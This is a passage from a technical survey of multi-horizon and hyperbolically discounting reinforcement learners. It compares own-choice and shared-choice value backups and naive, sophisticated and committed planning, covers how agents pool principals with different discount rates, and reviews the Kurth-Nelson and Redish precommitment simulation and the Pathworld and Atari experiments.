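The identity has the same policy π on both sides, so it can be used to evaluate a policy provided that every head evaluates that same policy. Standard Q-learning doesn't meet this condition, because its target takes a maximum over actions, and the maximizing action can differ between heads with different discount factors.

A designer can write the target for head i in two ways. An own-choice backup uses

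r + γ_i max_b Q_i(s′, b),

so each head assumes that its own favourite action comes next. A shared-choice backup uses

r + γ_i Q_i(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Σ_j w_j Q_j(s′, a*).

Here every head assumes the action that the whole agent would take.

With own-choice backups, each head is an ordinary Q-learner that ignores the others. If the values sit in a table, the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate shrinks suitably, each head converges to the optimal values for its own discount factor. This is the same guarantee that ordinary Q-learning has. But the sum now mixes the values of different policies, and there may be no policy that earns it. For any first action,

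Σ w_i max_π Q_i(π) ≥ max_π Σ w_i Q_i(π),

because letting each head pick its own plan can't do worse than making them all share one. The left side is what the own-choice agent computes. The right side is the value of the best single plan, which is what a naive agent computes. The two are equal if one plan is best for every head. Otherwise the own-choice agent overvalues the action.

### The gym problem with many heads

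The gym problem shows what each backup does. The figures here are calculated directly from the definitions; Fedus and colleagues do not report them. With k = 1, each grid point is a discount factor, and with infinitely many heads, all discount factors from 0 to 1 get equal weight.

Once the agent has bought the membership, the value of exercising is 30γ − 16 for a head with discount factor γ, and the value of going home is 0. Exercising therefore has the higher value for heads with γ above 8/15 (about 0.53). Its value is 11 at γ = 0.9 and −7 at γ = 0.3. The average over all heads is 15 − 16 = −1, so the agent goes home whichever backup it uses.

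The backups differ in what they pass back to the first state. With own-choice backups, the heads above 8/15 count on exercising and the others count on going home, so buying is worth

−1 + ∫ γ(30γ − 16) dγ from 8/15 to 1 = −1 + 2.76 = 1.76.

The best real plan, to buy and exercise, is worth only 1. The extra 0.76 arises because the patient heads' values depend on an exercise session whose penalty is left out of the impatient heads' values. The agent buys the membership, goes home and loses 1 in every episode. As with the naive Q-learner, more training doesn't help.

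With shared-choice backups, every head's target for buying uses the action the agent would actually take next, which is going home. All heads then value buying at −1, so the agent stays out, which is the sophisticated choice.

An agent with five equally weighted heads, whose discount factors are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, makes the same decisions as one with infinitely many heads. Its own-choice value of buying is 1.68, and the shared-choice value is −1.

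### Where own-choice agents stop being naive

In the gym problem the own-choice agent behaves exactly like a naive one, but a small change in the membership price makes them act differently. If membership costs 2.5, the best plan that involves buying is worth −2.5 − 8 + 10 = −0.5, so naive, sophisticated and committed agents all stay out. The own-choice agent values buying at −2.5 + 2.76 = 0.26, so it buys, goes home and loses 2.5. The same happens at any price between 2 and 2.76, and this behaviour fits none of the three planning modes.

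The overvaluation can also stop an agent from ever acting. Suppose that at each step the agent can take 11 at once, start a job that pays 110 ten steps later, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. With k = 1, taking the 11 is worth 11 and starting the job is worth 110/11 = 10. Naive, sophisticated and committed agents all take the 11 immediately. For an own-choice agent, heads with γ above about 0.79 favour the job and the rest favour the 11. Waiting is no head's favourite, since it only delays whatever that head ranks first. But after waiting, every head can assume that its own favourite comes next, so the sum for waiting is

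∫₀¹ γ · max(11, 110γ¹⁰) dγ = 12.06.

This is the highest of the three sums, so the agent waits at every step and never collects anything. Lattimore and Hutter's naive agent also postpones forever, but in its environment a better reward is always one step ahead, whereas here waiting improves nothing.

Own-choice backups are exactly naive when discounting is quasi-hyperbolic. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a weighted sum of two heads, one with γ = 0 and weight 1−β, and one with γ = δ and weight β. The head with γ = 0 gives no weight to anything after the present step, so the only continuation in the sum is the δ-optimal one, which is also the naive agent's plan. An own-choice agent can depart from naive planning only if at least two heads give weight to the future and have different optimal continuations.

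The same fault can arise outside discounting, whenever a program trains several Q-learners separately and acts on the sum of their values. Q-decomposition does this, with each learner handling one part of the reward. Suppose one learner counts only apples and another only oranges, and a path leads to a fork with ten apples on one side and ten oranges on the other. Each learner values the path at 10, so the sum is 20, although the agent can collect only 10 pieces of fruit there. The agent would choose that path over one leading to six apples and six oranges, where it could collect all 12. As with the value heads, the remedy is to compute each learner's target using the action that the combined agent will take.

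### What shared-choice heads settle on

If shared-choice heads have stopped changing, they all hold values of the same policy π. The identity then applies, so the heads' weighted sum for each action is the hyperbolic value of taking that action now and following π afterwards, with discounting measured from the current step. The agent picks the action with the highest sum, so π satisfies Skalse and Abate's definition of a sophisticated policy. The same holds for any other pooled discount function.

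The heads may never stop changing. In an episodic task with table-based heads, they should converge as long as the agent keeps trying every action and no two actions tie. They converge first in the states just before the end, where no later choice matters, then one step earlier, and so on back to the start, as in Skalse and Abate's backward construction.

Shared-choice heads can fail to converge in tasks without an end. In the two-state example of Eshwar and colleagues, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, which corresponds to two equally weighted heads with discount factors 0 and 0.8. The only equilibrium is to choose at random between waiting and the quick reward. An agent that always takes the action with the highest sum can't maintain that mixture, so it keeps switching. Own-choice heads converge reliably, but their sum may not describe any policy, whereas the sum of shared-choice heads is meaningful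 when they converge.

### Which kind of agent Fedus and colleagues built

Fedus and colleagues write that their heads learn through standard Q-learning, but they don't specify the next action in each head's target. Taken literally, standard Q-learning means own-choice backups, but their derivation uses a single policy for all discount factors, which is consistent only with shared-choice backups. Moghimi and colleagues describe the grid and the weights in the released code, but not the next action. If the heads use own-choice backups, the agent is roughly naive and overvalues situations in which its heads disagree. If they use shared-choice backups, it is sophisticated wherever it converges.

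The agent's multi-step targets complicate both verdicts. The agent builds on Rainbow, a strong version of deep Q-learning, and adds up three steps of observed rewards before using any estimate. An episode of the gym problem fits into three steps, so the target for buying would contain no estimate and the choice of backup wouldn't matter. If the agent exercised after a fraction q of the purchases in its stored experience, buying would be worth −1 + 2q on average. The agent prefers to go home once it has bought, so q would fall until only exploratory exercise sessions remained, and the agent would stop buying. It would look sophisticated in this short task even with own-choice backups. In a longer task, where the decision to exercise comes three or more steps after the purchase, the estimates would matter again and the overvaluation could return.

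Fedus and colleagues' demonstration task, Pathworld, can't distinguish naive, sophisticated and committed agents either. The agent chooses one of several paths, then follows it until it reaches the end or dies. Because there are no later choices, all heads evaluate the same continuation, and all three kinds of agent choose the same path. Pathworld tests whether the weighted sum approximates hyperbolic values, not how the agent plans.

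They also trained a version, Multi-Rainbow, which learns all the heads but acts only on the one with the largest discount factor. The other heads affect its behaviour only through shared layers. This agent acts as an ordinary exponential discounter, so the three modes coincide, and the two backups are identical for the head that chooses the actions.

### Objections to a policy without a clock

Schultheis and colleagues object that the value function and policy in this design are static. In their own continuous-time theory, which measures time from the start, both depend on time as well as state.

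Their equations also show how the agent's beliefs should change. For the hyperbolic curve 1/(1+kt), an agent that has survived until time t should expect a hazard rate of k/(1+kt), and from then on it should still discount hyperbolically, but with that rate in place of k. In the gym problem, k falls from 1 to 1/2 after the first step. The benefit of exercise has a weight of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, so exercising is worth −16 + 20 = 4, compared with −1 if the clock resets.

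This is a serious objection to the hazard-rate justification, which assumes that λ is drawn once per episode. Resetting the weights at every step amounts to assuming that a new λ is drawn each time. In a gym problem with real hazards, buying and exercising would earn 1 on average and buying and leaving would lose 1, so leaving would be a mistake. The objection is much weaker if the designer wants to model human impatience.

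Moghimi and colleagues call the stationary design "theoretically incoherent" because its policy need not be optimal for any fixed objective. They are right about maximisation. With own-choice backups the problem is, if anything, worse than they suggest, because the agent may act on values that no policy can achieve. With shared-choice backups, "incoherent" is too strong, because although a sophisticated policy doesn't maximise one fixed objective either, it does satisfy a precise equilibrium condition.

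### Weights that shift with time

Moghimi and colleagues' remedy keeps the value heads and changes the weights. Seen from the start of the episode, a reward that arrives j steps after time t has the weight

d(t+j) = Σ w_i γ_i^(t+j) = Σ (w_i γ_i^t) · γ_i^j.

Head i already supplies the factor γ_i^j, so at time t the agent only has to give that head a weight proportional to w_i γ_i^t. Moghimi and colleagues divide by the total so that the weights add up to 1:

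w_{i,t} = w_i γ_i^t / Σ_j w_j γ_j^t.

The division doesn't affect which action ranks highest. Over time, weight moves from the impatient heads to the patient ones, until almost all of it is on the head with the largest discount factor.

Under the hazard-rate reading, the formula for these weights is Bayes' rule. If w_i is the initial probability that the chance of surviving each step is γ_i, then γ_i^t is the probability of surviving t steps in that case. The shifting weights are the updated beliefs that Schultheis and colleagues derive, with a finite list of possible hazard rates.

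In the gym problem, each head's weight at the second state is proportional to γ. Before the division, exercising is worth

∫₀¹ γ(30γ − 16) dγ = 10 − 8 = 2,

and after it, 4. Both are positive, so the agent exercises. In Skalse and Abate's example, where an agent can take 2 now or 3 one step later, the same heads give waiting a value of 1.5 at step zero and 2.25 at step two. The agent takes the 2 in one case and waits in the other, as a committed agent should.

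Shifting the weights isn't enough to make an agent committed, because the result also depends on the backup. Moghimi and colleagues' algorithm combines shifting weights with shared-choice backups. It finds the action with the highest time-weighted value in the next state, then uses that action in every head's target. The heads evaluate a policy that depends on time, so the network also takes the step number as an input. With this combination, buying the ordinary membership is worth −1 + 2 = 1, which is what the plan delivers.

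An agent with shifted weights and own-choice backups would pass the original gym problem but fail the version with the membership at 2.5. It would value buying at 0.26, buy, and then exercise, for a total of −0.5 measured from the start. The table gives the calculated behaviour for all four combinations.

| Backup | Weights | Membership costs 1 | Membership costs 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-choice | fixed | buys, goes home | buys, goes home |
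| Shared-choice | fixed | stays out | stays out |
| Own-choice | shifting | buys, exercises | buys, exercises |
| Shared-choice | shifting | buys, exercises | stays out |

Only the two shared-choice rows match a planning mode at both prices, sophisticated with fixed weights and committed with shifting ones.

This affects how to read the Atari comparison between the shifting-weight agent and the resetting one. Moghimi and colleagues describe the resetting agent as a variant of their own algorithm and attribute the difference in performance to the weights alone. If only the weights differ, the resetting agent also has shared-choice backups. The comparison is then between a committed learner and one that aims at a sophisticated policy, so it provides no evidence about own-choice agents.

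The coarse grid adds another difference between those two agents. The head with a discount factor of 0 has about a third of the weight at the first step. Under the shifting formula, its weight drops to zero from the second step on, because 0^t = 0 for every t above 0. The resetting agent gives that head the same weight at every step as at the first. Part of the performance gap may therefore come from the resetting agent's strong and lasting bias towards immediate reward, which a finer grid would reduce.

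## Agents that pool principals with different discount rates

An agent can be time-inconsistent even if everyone it serves is consistent. Suppose a household robot works for two principals who both discount exponentially, one patient and one impatient, and it ranks plans by their average value to the two. Its discount function is the pooled form, d(t) = Σ w_i γ_i^t. With equal weights on γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the first step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.70, the second by 0.76 and the third by 0.81. The factor approaches 0.9 as the delay grows, because the impatient principal's term shrinks faster. Since the factor isn't constant, Strotz's theorem applies, and in some tasks a robot that measures delay from the present will abandon its plans.

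Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that every such weighted average is biased towards the present if the discount factors differ. They also prove that any collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't copy one member's must be time-inconsistent. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that this second result assumes the group discounts a given delay in the same way at every date, and that a group can be consistent if the weights it gives its members change over time.

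### Two principals and one choice

In this example, the robot chooses at step 2 between a reward of 10 immediately and a reward of 13 at step 3. Both principals agree on the value of each reward and differ only in patience.

| Option | Patient (γ = 0.9) | Impatient (γ = 0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at step 2, valued at the start | 8.10 | 2.50 | 5.30 |
| 13 at step 3, valued at the start | 9.48 | 1.63 | 5.55 |
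| 10 at step 2, valued at step 2 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 13 at step 3, valued at step 2 | 11.70 | 6.50 | 9.10 |

The patient principal always prefers the 13 and the impatient one always prefers the 10, but the strength of their preferences changes over time. At the start, waiting for the 13 raises the patient principal's value by 1.38 and lowers the impatient one's by 0.88, so waiting has the higher average value. At step 2, waiting raises the patient principal's value by 1.70 but lowers the impatient one's by 3.50, so taking the 10 has the higher average value.

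A committed robot keeps the start of the episode as its reference point. By step 2 its weights are proportional to 0.9² and 0.5², which gives the patient principal 76% of the weight. Waiting is then worth 10.47, which is more than 10, so the robot waits.

Naive and sophisticated robots both take the 10, but they behave differently if there is also an exit at the start that gives 5.4 immediately. The naive robot turns down the exit because it expects 5.55, and then takes the 10, which was worth only 5.30 at the start. The sophisticated robot foresees that it would take the 10, so it takes the exit. The committed robot turns down the exit and gets the 5.55.

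If the robot learns each principal's value with own-choice backup, the patient principal's estimate is based on getting the 13 and the impatient principal's on getting the 10. The two estimates average 5.99 at the start, which no plan delivers. This robot would refuse even an exit worth 5.8, which the other three would accept, and would end up with the 10.

### What each mode means for the principals

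Commitment favours the patient principal more and more over time. With these discount factors, the patient principal's weight reaches 95% at step 5 and 99.7% at step 10. In the example, commitment is worth 9.48 to the patient principal and 1.63 to the impatient one, discounted to the start, while taking the reward of 10 is worth 8.10 and 2.50.

Resetting the weights at every step favours the impatient principal, but it can also hurt both. Suppose the two principals in the gym problem have γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1. At the start, buying the membership and exercising is worth 8.9 to the patient principal and −2.3 to the impatient one, an average of 3.3, so a naive agent buys the membership. Exercising is then worth 11 to the patient principal and −13 to the impatient one, an average of −1, so the agent goes home. Both principals lose 1, whereas they would have lost nothing if the agent had stayed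 at home. If they had agreed at the start to follow the plan with the highest average, resetting the weights would break that agreement. A plan that every principal ranks first avoids this problem, because none of them will change their ranking.

A sophisticated agent never buys the membership, which spares both principals the loss but gives up the plan with the highest average value.

### Why consistent pooling needs a memory

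*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) derives the committed agent's changing weights from general conditions on rational choice. Its opening example is an agent that must choose between work and play at every step. Work gives a reward of 0.3, and its principal has γ = 0.9. Play gives a reward of 0.5, and its principal has γ = 0.5. Adding the two principals' values gives 3.00 for always working, 3.20 for playing once and then working, 3.18 for playing twice and then working, and 1.00 for always playing. The naive agent plays now and plans to work from the next step on. It does the same at every step, so it always plays and gets 1.00, the lowest of the four values.

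Foresight alone doesn't help here. A sophisticated agent with a stationary policy also plays forever, because working today wouldn't change what it does tomorrow and would yield 0.2 less than playing.

Pitis asks whether any method of combining principals could avoid this while satisfying four conditions:

- The preferences of each principal and of the agent satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for treating choices between gambles as maximising an expected value.
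- All these preferences are dynamically consistent, meaning that today's ranking of tomorrow's options matches tomorrow's ranking.
- If every principal is indifferent between two options, so is the agent.
- The method works for any set of principals, including ones with different discount factors, and each principal can affect the result.

No method satisfies all four if the agent's preferences depend only on the current state. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the first and third conditions make the agent's value a weighted sum of the principals' values, with the same weights in every state. Consistency gives the agent a discount factor of its own, γ_Σ. Now compare two ways of continuing after some action, and let Δ_i be the difference between them for principal i, measured at the next step. The agent can discount each principal's difference and then add, or add and then discount,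 so for two principals

w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂ = γ_Σ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂).

If the first principal is indifferent, Δ₁ = 0 and γ_Σ must equal γ₂. If the second is indifferent, γ_Σ must equal γ₁. γ_Σ can meet both conditions only if the principals are equally patient.

Pitis's remedy is to let the agent's preferences depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor, as in the shifting-weight algorithm of Moghimi and colleagues. In the work and play example, the weights after one step are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play. Work is then worth 0.27 and play 0.25, so the agent works from that point on. The agent needs to store only one extra number per principal.

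If the discount factors are fixed, the agent needs to track only the number of steps so far. Pitis also allows discount factors that depend on the state and action, and then the agent has to track the path it took. The rule fixes only the ratios between the weights, so it leaves γ_Σ undetermined, which Pitis treats as an open ethical question.

A designer who drops one of the theorem's conditions can build a pooled agent that isn't committed. Naive and sophisticated agents with fixed weights are not dynamically consistent, and an agent with a single compromise discount factor doesn't meet the third condition.

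### Optimal policies with several discount factors

Feinberg and Shwartz had studied the committed agent's problem three decades earlier. In *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994), they maximise a sum of discounted rewards, each with its own discount factor, measured from the start. They show that a stationary policy, even a randomised one, may not come close to the optimum, even when the task has finitely many states and actions. In the work and play example, an agent that plays with a fixed probability p at every step gets 3 − 2p, so no stationary policy earns more than 3.00, while the best plan earns 3.20.

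Finite tasks, however, always have an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the time, and that stops depending on the time after some step N. *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) explains why. The most patient principal's share of the total grows until even the smallest loss that principal could suffer from a suboptimal action outweighs anything the others could gain from it. From then on, every action must be optimal for the most patient principal. If several actions are, the next most patient principal's preferences break the tie, and so on down the order.

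The proof also limits how late this can happen. In the work and play example, the patient principal loses 0.3 from one step of play. The other principal can gain at most 1, and this maximum is multiplied by 5/9 at each step, relative to the patient principal's values. Since (5/9)³ is the first power below 0.3, the patient principal must be in full control by step 3. The agent actually switches to work at step 1.

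*Mixed Criteria*, by Feinberg and Shwartz, and work by Carmon also show that adding time to the state turns the task into one with ordinary exponential discounting. The agent uses the largest discount factor, γ₁, and multiplies principal i's reward at step n by (γ_i/γ₁)^n. With γ₁ = 0.9, the reward for play falls from 0.50 to 0.28 after one step, while the reward for work stays at 0.30. A standard Q-learner that receives the step number can therefore learn the committed policy with a single value estimate.

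### How the method of pooling fixes the mode

The simplest way to pool principals is to average their rewards and choose one discount factor. The resulting agent discounts exponentially, so it plans the same way in all three modes and never reverses a preference. But this method loses the differences between the principals' discount rates. In the example with the 10 and the 13, both principals have the same rewards, so the agent's choice depends only on γ. It waits for the 13 if γ is above 0.77 and takes the 10 if γ is below that.

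An agent that uses a compromise discount factor can act against a preference that all its principals share. Suppose a binding deal pays 48 now, costs 140 at the next step and pays 100 one step later. The deal is worth 3 both to a principal with γ = 0.9 and to one with γ = 0.5. An agent that uses a compromise of γ = 0.7 values it at −1 and refuses it.

This refusal can be defended on the grounds that, one step later, both principals would value the rest of the deal negatively. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) describes work by Feng and Ke, who require a planner to respect a unanimous preference only if later generations share it. If people differ only in patience, any single discount factor above that of the least patient person meets this weaker condition.

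Summing separate value estimates keeps the principals' time preferences, but whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or committed depends on the backup and the weights. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) show that own-choice backup, where each estimate assumes its own preferred next action, can stall an agent even if all the estimates share one discount factor. In their example, an agent can pursue either of two goals, each of which ends the episode, or stay where it is. If the goals give equal rewards and γ is above 0.5, the agent never moves. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) had already found that sums learned with Q-learning give suboptimal behaviour, while sums learned with Sarsa, which uses the agent's actual next action, give an optimal policy. When the discount factors differ, using the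 actual next action leads to a sophisticated policy instead, unless the weights also shift.

The table shows what each design gives in the two-principal example.

| Design | Expected value at the start | Value delivered | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-choice backup, fixed weights | 5.99 | 5.30 | roughly naive |
| Shared-choice backup, fixed weights | 5.30 | 5.30 | sophisticated |
| Shared-choice backup, shifting weights | 5.55 | 5.55 | committed |
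| The same network with its clock stuck at zero | 5.55 | 5.30 | naive |

The principals could also vote, but voting on whole plans tends to produce cycles, even if the voters differ only in patience. Pakhnin explains that the plan preferred by the voter with the median discount factor loses to one that offers slightly more early and late and slightly less in between. The most and least patient voters both prefer that plan, for the same reason that both principals like the deal above.

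Voting one step at a time can work better. Pakhnin describes a procedure in which people vote at each date on what share of a common resource to consume, and correctly foresee later votes. If they differ only in patience, the outcome is the plan the median voter likes best. That voter discounts exponentially, so naive, sophisticated and committed planning all give the same result. Voting also prevents the wasted membership in the original gym problem. Anyone with γ above 0.59 votes to buy, and anyone with γ above 0.53 votes to exercise, so everyone in a majority for buying also votes to exercise. But voting doesn't account for how much each person has at stake, and with only two principals every disagreement is a tie.

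When principals want different things, the group's decision depends on how they expect later votes to go. Suppose entering a building lowers each of three principals' reward by 1. Inside, going left is worth 3 to Ann and going right is worth 3 to Bob. Cal wants to stay outside but would choose left once inside. If Ann and Bob each expect to get their way, they vote to enter, and Bob loses 1 and gains nothing because Ann and Cal then vote to go left. If Bob foresees Cal's vote, he joins Cal in voting against entering, and the group stays outside. The first case resembles own-choice backup, and the second resembles shared-choice backup.

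### Should the weights drift towards the patient?

Millner and Heal prove that, with fixed discount factors, pooled preferences are time-consistent if and only if the weights drift according to the rule that Pitis derives. They also argue that this drift needn't be favouritism, because the same rankings follow from constant weights if each person's welfare includes what they have already enjoyed, discounted from the start.

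Millner and Heal's main example is a pair of twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and spends quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who resets the weights gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada to make the twins equal again. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, because Ada has already had her share of the benefit.

This argument is weaker when the impatient principal hasn't received anything. In the choice between the 10 and the 13, no reward arrives before step 2, but by then the impatient principal's weight has fallen from 50% to 24%. The remaining justification is that this principal cared little about step 2 when the robot set the original weights. That is enough only if someone's preferences at the start should bind them later, even when their own ranking of the options hasn't changed.

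The case for drift is also weaker if the principals change. Millner and Heal describe a country that decides in each generation how much oil to extract. They find it plausible that each generation will weigh its own members' opinions afresh, but they offer this as a prediction, not an ethical claim. Pitis objects more directly that consistency lets the first decision maker's preferences determine all later decisions. Pakhnin adds that when an agent divides goods among people, instead of choosing one outcome for all of them, drifting weights eventually leave everyone but the most patient with almost nothing.

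Evidence about what people do is limited. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiment, about three quarters of the people who chose for a group showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by the study's measure. Millner and Heal point out that these people made one-off choices and could never revise a plan, so the experiment can't distinguish resetting from drifting weights. They also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, in which the data often fit drifting weights.

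Pitis proposes two compromises. An agent can reset the weights only every N steps, which in the work and play example means playing once every N steps. Or it can let old weights fade gradually, by updating the weights at each step as a committed agent would and then mixing them with the original weights in the proportions η and 1 − η. With η = 1 the agent is committed, and with η = 0 it resets them completely at every step. If γ_Σ is 0.9, a direct calculation shows that the agent plays once and then works if η is above 0.9, plays a few more times before working if η is between 0.6 and 0.9, and plays forever if η is below 0.6.

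Fading also lets the agent adapt if its principals' wishes change. In Pitis's variant of the example, the principals gradually come to want play only once every ten steps. With η = 0.95, the agent plays once, works for 23 steps and then adopts the new pattern. By the standards of the first step, this behavior is worth 3.163, compared with 3.200 for full commitment and 2.635 for resetting at every step.

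## Experiments with trained reinforcement learners

Some learners, such as Eshwar's shopkeeper, use an algorithm designed for one planning mode. For the rest, the mode can be predicted from the backup and the weights, but an experiment can test that prediction only in a task where the modes lead to different actions. The best-known experiments on multi-horizon learners measured game scores or value estimates rather than planning mode. A lesser-known simulation from 2010 tested planning more directly, because the agent could remove one of its own later options.

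### A learner that binds itself

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010), in *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, simulated an agent that faces two choices, 100 steps apart. The second is between a reward of 10 after 1 step and a reward of 50 after 50 steps. At the first, the agent can keep that later choice open or bind itself by removing the option of 10. Binding is a commitment device, and in this task it carries no penalty.

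The agent consisted of 1,000 exponential learners with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its average discount function was close to 1/(1+t). The design comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (2009). In the 2010 version, each learner kept its own value estimates, and the agent averaged them before choosing an action.

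After training, the agent took the sooner reward 5.2 times as often as the later one when it had the choice. But when it could give up the sooner reward in advance, it did so 2.3 times as often as it kept the choice open. An exponential discounter cannot have both preferences.

The ratios are moderate because the agent didn't always take the higher-valued option. The ratios are consistent with a rule that picks each option with a probability proportional to its average value. A direct calculation with this rule gives 5.2 to 1 for the sooner reward and 2.4 to 1 for binding.

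Together, the two preferences indicate a single planning mode. The table lists calculated values for agents that discount by exactly 1/(1+t) and always take the better option.

| Agent | Value of binding | Value of keeping the choice | What it does if not bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.331 | 0.331 | takes the 10 |
| Own-choice backup, fixed weights | 0.331 | 0.332 | takes the 10 |
| Sophisticated | 0.331 | 0.098 | takes the 10 |
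| Committed | 0.331 | 0.331 | waits for the 50 |

Only the sophisticated agent has a reason to bind itself. The naive agent expects to wait for the reward of 50 anyway, and the committed agent will wait, so neither has a reason to bind. An agent with own-choice backups can never prefer to bind, whatever the rewards, because each of its learners calculates its estimates as if its own favourite option will come next, so removing an option can't raise any of those estimates.

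This agent is sophisticated because of its learning rule. After each move, every learner updates towards the reward plus its own discounted estimate for the state the agent actually entered. The value of the open choice therefore settles at an average of the two outcomes, weighted by how often the agent takes each. The agent mostly takes the 10, so the open choice is worth little from a distance. This is why Kurth-Nelson and Redish call the model sophisticated. In effect it has a shared-choice backup, learned from its own behaviour as in Sarsa.

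The agent keeps the choice open about 30% of the time, so it doesn't fully meet Skalse and Abate's definition, which allows only the best actions. An agent with the same learning rule that always took the better option would bind itself every time and meet the definition in this task.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish add that an agent must experience the outcomes repeatedly to learn binding in this way. An agent that looks ahead could bind itself in a situation it had never encountered.

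### Why three other models never bound themselves

Kurth-Nelson and Redish ran the same task with three other models of hyperbolic discounting, each of which keeps a single value per state:

- The average-reward model subtracts a fixed amount for each step of delay. The amount depends on the agent's average reward per step.
- The HDTD model, short for hyperbolically discounted temporal difference, tracks the average reward per trial, R. Each further step of delay turns a value V into VR/(V+R).
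- The semi-Markov model treats a whole wait of d steps as one long state and multiplies by 1/(1+kd) at the end of it.

All three produce a hyperbolic curve when a single path leads to a single reward. But whenever one preferred the sooner reward, it also preferred to keep the choice open.

This follows from a short proof. Before discounting over the 100-step delay, the value of the open choice lies between the values of the sooner and the later reward. Being bound is worth the same as the later reward. If the agent prefers the sooner reward, the open choice is therefore worth more than being bound. If discounting also preserves order, so that the larger of two values stays larger after the same delay, the open choice remains worth more over all 100 steps and the agent never binds itself.

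The distributed model avoids this result because it represents each state by 1,000 values instead of one. The proof still applies to each individual learner. With these rewards, a learner prefers the later one only if its discount factor is above about 0.968, which is true of 32 of the 1,000 learners. The other 968 prefer both the sooner reward and the open choice. When the rewards are close, these impatient learners dominate the average. From 100 steps further away, their estimates are close to zero, so the 32 patient learners determine which option has the higher average. The same shift occurs in an agent that pools patient and impatient principals.

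The other models may need only a small change to show the effect. *Discounting of reward sequences*, which tests competing models of hyperbolic discounting, mentions unpublished simulations in which the HDTD model did bind itself. In these simulations, R was the reward still available in the trial instead of the trial's total. This change presumably breaks the assumption that discounting preserves order, since the bound and unbound branches can have different amounts of reward remaining. The 2010 results are therefore evidence against the published version of HDTD, but not against every model with one value per state.

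### How far the result depends on the settings

Binding requires the agent to prefer the sooner reward when it is near, but not when it is still far off. Kurth-Nelson and Redish varied the size of this reward and found a middle range in which the agent preferred it but bound itself in advance against taking it. With exact hyperbolic discounting and the other settings unchanged, the range can be calculated directly and runs from about 2 to 34.

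The agent's preference for binding also grows with the delay between the two choices. For rewards of 10 and 50, it prefers to bind once this delay exceeds 11.25 − 1/k steps, which is 10.25 steps when k = 1. Rachlin and Green found the same pattern in 1972 with pigeons that could switch off a sooner reward in advance.

In the simulations, steeper discounting (a higher k) made binding less likely when the delay was 5 steps and more likely when it was 100. By the formula above, an agent with a 5-step delay both prefers the sooner reward and binds itself only if k is between about 0.09 and 0.16. With a long delay, a steep discounter barely distinguishes between the two arrival times, so it chooses by the size of the reward. Kurth-Nelson and Redish conclude that very impulsive people may be especially willing to bind themselves if someone offers the means early enough.

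The number of learners affected whether the agent bound itself. With k = 5, the agent with 1,000 learners did so, but the agent with 100 didn't, although their discount curves looked almost the same. Raising the discount factor of the most patient of the 100 learners from 0.99 to 0.999 was enough to make that agent bind itself too.

A calculation suggests why, assuming that each discount factor is a grid point raised to the power k and that the rewards stayed the same. With k = 5, the most patient of the 100 learners has a discount factor of about 0.951. This is below the 0.968 needed to prefer the later reward, so no learner prefers it and no average of them can favour binding. With 1,000 learners, six are patient enough. With k = 1, three would be patient enough even among 100 learners, and the agent should still bind itself about twice as often as it does not.

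Any test that uses a commitment device is hard to interpret, because an agent that declines to bind itself may be naive, or it may be sophisticated but lack a patient enough value head. A typical multi-horizon network, with ten heads, is more likely to lack one than a system with 1,000 learners.

### Pathworld and the first Atari results

Fedus and colleagues did not test their deep-learning version of this idea in a comparable way. In their Pathworld task, path number i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i, so longer paths give a larger reward but less reward per step. They trained agents in a safe environment, then compared the agents' value estimates with the true expected rewards when every step carried an unknown risk of dying.

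With the correct k of 0.05, the hyperbolic agent's mean squared error was 0.002, compared with 0.566 to 2.809 for exponential agents. Doubling k raised the error to 0.493, and halving it raised the error to 0.814. When the risk came from a uniform distribution instead of an exponential one, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, only slightly below the best exponential agent's 0.266.

These errors in estimating values needn't change what an agent does. An exponential agent with γ = 0.975 picked the best path in the original setting despite its less accurate estimates. Pathworld also can't distinguish the planning modes, because it contains only one decision.

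Fedus and colleagues then tested a hyperbolic version of Rainbow on 19 randomly chosen Atari games, with three training runs per game. It beat ordinary Rainbow on 14 of the games. But Multi-Rainbow, which learns the same value heads and acts only on the one that discounts the future least, did nearly as well, with no significant difference between the two. The researchers attribute the improvement to the extra predictions, which help the network's shared layers learn, rather than to hyperbolic behaviour. Their experiment with C51, a simpler agent, supports this explanation, because extra heads improved its scores in 9 of 10 games even though it still acted on a single exponential head.

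The researchers had little reason to expect more from hyperbolic discounting in these games. They say it should help when the agent faces an unknown risk and has to choose between small early rewards and large late ones. The only risk added in their Atari setup was that the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action.

The hyperbolic agent may also have had few preferences that could reverse. If it used the settings published for Multi-Rainbow (k = 0.01 and a top discount factor of 0.99) and the grid that Moghimi and colleagues describe, a direct calculation gives a discount function that falls by 14% at the first step and by just under 2% at each later step. A reward 100 steps away gets a weight of 0.16 rather than the intended hyperbola's 0.50. After the first step, such an agent discounts almost exponentially. The lack of a difference between the two Atari agents is therefore weak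 evidence about hyperbolic discounting and no evidence about planning mode.

### A committed learner on 50 games

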